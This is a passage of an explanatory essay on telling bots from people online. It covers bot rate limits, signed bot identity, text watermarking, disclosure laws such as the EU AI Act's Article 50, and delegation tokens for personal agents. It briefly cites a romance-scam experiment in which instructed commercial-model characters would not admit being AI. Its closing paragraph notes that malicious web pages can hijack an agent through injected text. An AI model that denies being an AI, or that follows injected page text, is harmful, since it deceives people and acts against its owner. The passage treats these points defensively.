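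PACT does not try to tell people from bots. Mozilla reasons that bots do harm mainly by acting on a scale no person could, so a website only needs to limit how much each visitor does. Porcelli objects that a subscription costs an attacker the same as it costs a customer. Mozilla would presumably accept that, since a thousand subscriptions still cost a thousand times as much as one. Its argument holds for password guessing and comment spam, where the harm comes from volume, but not for a romance scam, which needs only one account and patience. PACT is still a set of draft specifications.

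### Bots that sign their name

Labels instead let honest operators identify their bots as machines. A bot has always been able to give its name in a request's headers, but any other bot can give the same name. A scraper that uses the name of Google's crawler may get into sites that allow Google's crawler.

Web Bot Auth, a standard in development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets bots identify themselves with a signature. The bot's operator publishes a public key in a directory, and the bot signs its requests with the matching private key. Another bot would have to steal the private key to forge the signature. A website can look up the public key, check the signature to identify the operator, and admit or refuse the bot.

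A Web Bot Auth signature doesn't prove that a bot is harmless or identify the person it acts for. An unsigned request could come from a bot or a person, because people don't sign their requests either. Web Bot Auth will probably help sites identify traffic from large crawlers, but not from bots that imitate people.

### Marks on what machines make

A watermark labels the content instead of the visitor. Text watermarks usually tilt the model's choice of words slightly. In one common scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each new token, then favours one half. Ordinary text draws on the favoured half about 50% of the time. If the watermark raises that to 70%, a detector with the key would find about 140 favoured tokens in a 200-token passage, which is overwhelming evidence because chance would give 100, plus or minus about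 7. In a 20-token passage it would find about 14, which proves very little because chance would give 10, plus or minus about 2.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has said future Claude models will watermark their text. The watermark adds no hidden characters and doesn't identify the user. Under the EU code of practice that Anthropic and others signed, the threshold for watermarking is 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because a watermark can harm the quality of very short texts. The phishing emails that GPT-4 wrote for Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues averaged about 208 tokens, just over the threshold. A typical reply on a dating app or a social network is far below it.

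The C2PA standard, developed by a group of technology and media companies, has cameras and editing programs attach a signed provenance record of a picture's origin and edits. Any change to the record can be detected, but anyone can remove it, and some websites do so automatically to protect their users' privacy. The records therefore help a photographer prove that a picture is real more than they help a reader expose a fake.

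Both kinds of mark miss bots that make no content. *Personhood credentials* gives the example of a network that automatically selects and reposts real people's posts that suit its operator. The paper also describes a man who can no longer speak fluently and talks through an AI copy of his own voice. A bank that hangs up on synthetic voices would hang up on him, so even a reliable mark is a poor guide to whether someone is honest.

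### Disclosure laws

The EU has required labels since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of its AI Act took effect. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) explains how the article divides duties between providers and users. Companies that provide AI systems must ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with one, and must mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. Those who use the systems must disclose deepfakes and label some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

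A separate law, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market before August until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this period has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules also cover AI agents meant to interact with people. A voluntary code of practice shows companies how to comply. According to Faegre Drinker, it generally calls for several layers of marking, which makes sense because a watermark may survive when someone removes the provenance record.

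California's laws are narrower. Since July 2019, the state has banned the use of an undisclosed bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or sway a vote. A second law, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable user might think it is human.

One complaint about the European rules is that they help software identify AI content more than they help people. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, argues that someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark, because only a detector can read it. Platforms could fix this by checking for marks and showing a label, but the rules would still depend on the operator's cooperation.

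A hypothetical platform has 900 people and 100 bots, 70 of which belong to law-abiding companies and 30 to fraudsters. When a law requires bots to be labelled, the companies comply and the fraudsters don't. The share of bots among unlabelled accounts falls from 10% to about 3% (30 of 930). A user who assumes every unlabelled account is a person will be right more often than before, but still wrong about every fraudster's bot. The labels may even help the fraudsters a little, if people come to expect bots to be labelled.

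A transparency rule is unlikely to deter someone who is already risking prison for fraud. Operators can also run an open model on their own computers and, as *Personhood credentials* notes, sometimes remove the watermark by deleting a piece of code. In Gressel and colleagues' romance-scam experiment, instructions alone kept a character run on commercial models from admitting that it was an AI. Article 50 gives providers a reason to prevent this. That may be its most useful effect on fraud, because it would push careless and less skilled operators off the best models.

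The law has more effect on companies that would prefer not to disclose that their sales assistant is a machine. These companies have an address, revenue and a reputation, and a regulator can fine them without proving that anyone lost money.

### Bots that work for somebody

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents, programs that run errands online for their owners. A Dot can browse websites, send email and buy things through accounts its owner has connected. Like the ticket-buying agent in the earlier example, each is software that acts as a customer.

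Whether a website should let them in depends on what it is trying to protect.

| Service | What it needs to know | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| News site | Whether one visitor is taking thousands of pages | A limit per visitor, as in PACT |
| Ticket shop | How many separate buyers there are | One credential per person, whether or not an agent clicks |
| Bank | Whether the customer approved this payment | A signed permission from the customer |
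| Online survey | Whether each person gave their own answers | A credential limits the number of answers but can't show who wrote them |
| Dating site | Whether the person writes their own messages | Only behaviour, and that imperfectly |

For the first two services, an agent can use its owner's allowance. Mozilla suggests that an agent could carry its owner's PACT credentials, so that the owner loses access if the agent misbehaves. The company that runs the agent could also vouch for it, and each website could decide whether to accept that. *Personhood credentials* proposes something similar and adds that a site could tell when several agents belong to the same person. A seller on an auction site would then know if five bidders were all agents of one person.

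A bank needs more than proof that an agent belongs to a real customer, because the agent may still exceed its instructions. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) describes proposals for delegation tokens, which link an agent to the person it acts for and specify what it may do and for how long. A customer might let an agent spend up to $200 on train tickets before Friday. The bank could check the token and refuse a transfer to Hong Kong without deciding whether the request came from a person.

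The dating site has the hardest task, because its users want to talk to a person and a credential can't show whether its holder has handed the conversation over to an agent. *Personhood credentials* suggests watching for signs such as an account that is active at all hours, but that is a form of behavioural detection and has the same problem of false alarms. It would also be hard to decide whether a member who only asks an agent to polish a first message has broken a rule against using one.

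Even a well-designed permission covers only what the owner allowed. An agent reads web pages as it works, and a malicious page may contain text that changes what the agent does next. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that no current credential can verify whether an agent's reasoning has been manipulated. A hijacked agent would present the same valid token as before, though the permission's $200 limit and Friday deadline would still apply.
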